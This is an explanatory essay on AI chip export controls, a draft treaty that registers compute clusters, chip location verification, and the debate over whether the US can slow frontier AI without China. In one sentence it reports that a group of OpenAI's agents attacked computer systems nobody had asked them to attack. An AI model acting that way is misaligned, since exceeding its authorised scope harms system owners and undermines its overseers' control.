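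The permit gives Malaysian customs officers a legal basis for stopping a server on its way to China, which the United States cannot do at a Malaysian port. But it covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia. Engineers in Beijing could have used ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia every day without anyone applying for a permit.

Malaysia gave up little with this concession, since re-exporting servers creates few jobs. It would give up more by requiring checks on who rents the chips, because they would fall on some of Johor's largest customers. To help enforce the American rental rule, Malaysia would need to require those checks and admit inspectors.

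Singapore has shown that a host country can take some action under ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The transactions were worth about $390 million, and the servers had gone on to Malaysia. But a fraud charge requires deception, so this approach does not work against a customer who openly rents chips.

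If Malaysia is strict, neighbours such as Thailand gain by being lenient, unless they believe the United States will carry out its threat to impose trade and chip penalties on countries that tolerate evasion. But the United States also has to reward host countries that cooperate. Malaysia announced its permit ten days after Bloomberg reported that the United States was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, but the United States still imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia in November 2026.

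### A treaty that registers clusters

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft starts with the United States and China, because either could defeat it by staying out.

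The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. A single server with eight B200s, equal to about 20 H100s, would be over that limit.

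Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them. If an inspector picks 300 entries at random and goes to look for the chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

The calculation assumes that every chip was registered. An unregistered chip can never be in the sample, so inspectors would also have to count chips as they left the factory. This would be fairly easy at TSMC, but counting SMIC's output would require foreign monitors at Chinese factories. Smuggled chips already in China would be harder still to find.

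Rival countries have allowed monitors at each other's factories before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. AI chips would probably be harder to track, because missiles are large and countries make few of them, while a box of chips fits in a van.

A country that cheats or stays out could train more capable models while the others hold back. The draft proposes denying it chips, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, taking action against the dangerous project itself. That last step would risk war if the country were a nuclear power. For China and the United States, the better deterrent is probably that each would resume its own development if it caught the other cheating.

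### Chips that report their location

A registry would be easier to check if the location of chips could be verified remotely. In the most common proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

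If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in Hainan, China's southern island province, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can add delay to make a chip look further away but cannot make it look closer. The main technical danger is that someone extracts the chip's key and answers from a different machine.

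Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for export-controlled chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could do this, which customers could choose to install. A voluntary check catches few smugglers, because they can leave it off. Under a compulsory check, a buyer whose chips stop responding has to be refused more chips until it explains why.

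Location checks are useful against smuggling but not against rental, because a chip in Johor reports the same location whoever is using it. They also depend on trust in the country that runs the servers used for the checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for chip tracking. A treaty would probably need servers and open designs that both sides could inspect.

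### How far Amodei thinks America can slow alone

Any of these arrangements would take years to set up, and some AI developers want to slow down sooner. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for urgency in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he thinks similar behaviour by more capable agents could be catastrophic.

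Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make each model safe, without halting training.

Amodei also limits how far the democracies can go without China. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he writes that an American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that going further would let those projects overtake the American ones, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance. To protect the lead, he would deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, stop unauthorised distillation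 and tighten security at AI companies.

So the United States can slow down a little alone, and a lot only if China slows too. A simple model shows how much the second part matters. Let T be the American lead, in months of progress at the normal speed. If America then moves at a fraction s of normal speed and China at a fraction c, the lead after t months is:

T + (s − c) × t

Suppose America leads China by six months and slows its AI development for two years. If China continues at normal speed, America can slow to 75% of normal speed without falling behind. If export controls halve China's speed, America can slow to 25%.

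Amodei held the same position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and supports cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

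Anthropic would benefit commercially from some of these measures, and Shultz argues that Amodei presents distillation, a business problem, as a security threat. The company had already made a similar case in a paper on AI in 2028, urging tighter controls on compute so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by then. The Decoder reports that, in the paper, Anthropic said smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation were keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier.

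### Acting before China does

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has more room to act first than Amodei allows. Its real advantage over China, in this view, is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A country with that advantage could slow down for a while and still speed up again if it had to.

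Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies split American compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Parrack also considers the objection that export controls might fail during the slowdown, so the case for pacing depends partly on the rules on smuggling and rental.

*America First*, a self-described speculative essay, goes further and suggests that American action alone might work nearly as well as global coordination, and sooner. This is most plausible if Chinese developers learn largely by distilling American models, because c in the formula would then fall when s does, and America could slow down without losing its lead. But Chinese developers have also made real improvements of their own, so they would probably slow by less than America would.

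### Negotiating with Beijing

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* offers the MIRI draft as one possible template for an agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

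This disagreement with Amodei is largely about time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland estimates from a model that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A country with a six-month lead could accept that delay and still be ahead. No country could stay ahead if it alone delayed for ten years, so anyone who thinks ten years are necessary needs China to agree.

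China has so far refused. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Chinese fears of containment explain much of the refusal, which may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. He also warns that the science of verification is at an early stage, so it is unclear what could be reliably checked under a treaty. The US and Chinese governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The White House announced it during President Xi's state visit in September 2026.

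Other critics think the controls themselves make agreement less likely. Shultz says Amodei's recommendations inflame tensions with the country whose help America most needs on AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind American controls that whoever reaches human-level AI first will win everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report warning that China might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI projects, before the lead became permanent. A war over Taiwan would also stop most of the world's AI chip production.

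These critics are right that controls make diplomacy harder, but controls and treaties can coexist. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile plants in 1987, America and its allies were still restricting technology exports to the Soviets. Access to chips might even help negotiations, since it is one of the few things America could offer China in return for inspections. But granting that access would shrink the lead that Amodei wants to protect, and the offer will be worth less to China each year as its own factories improve.
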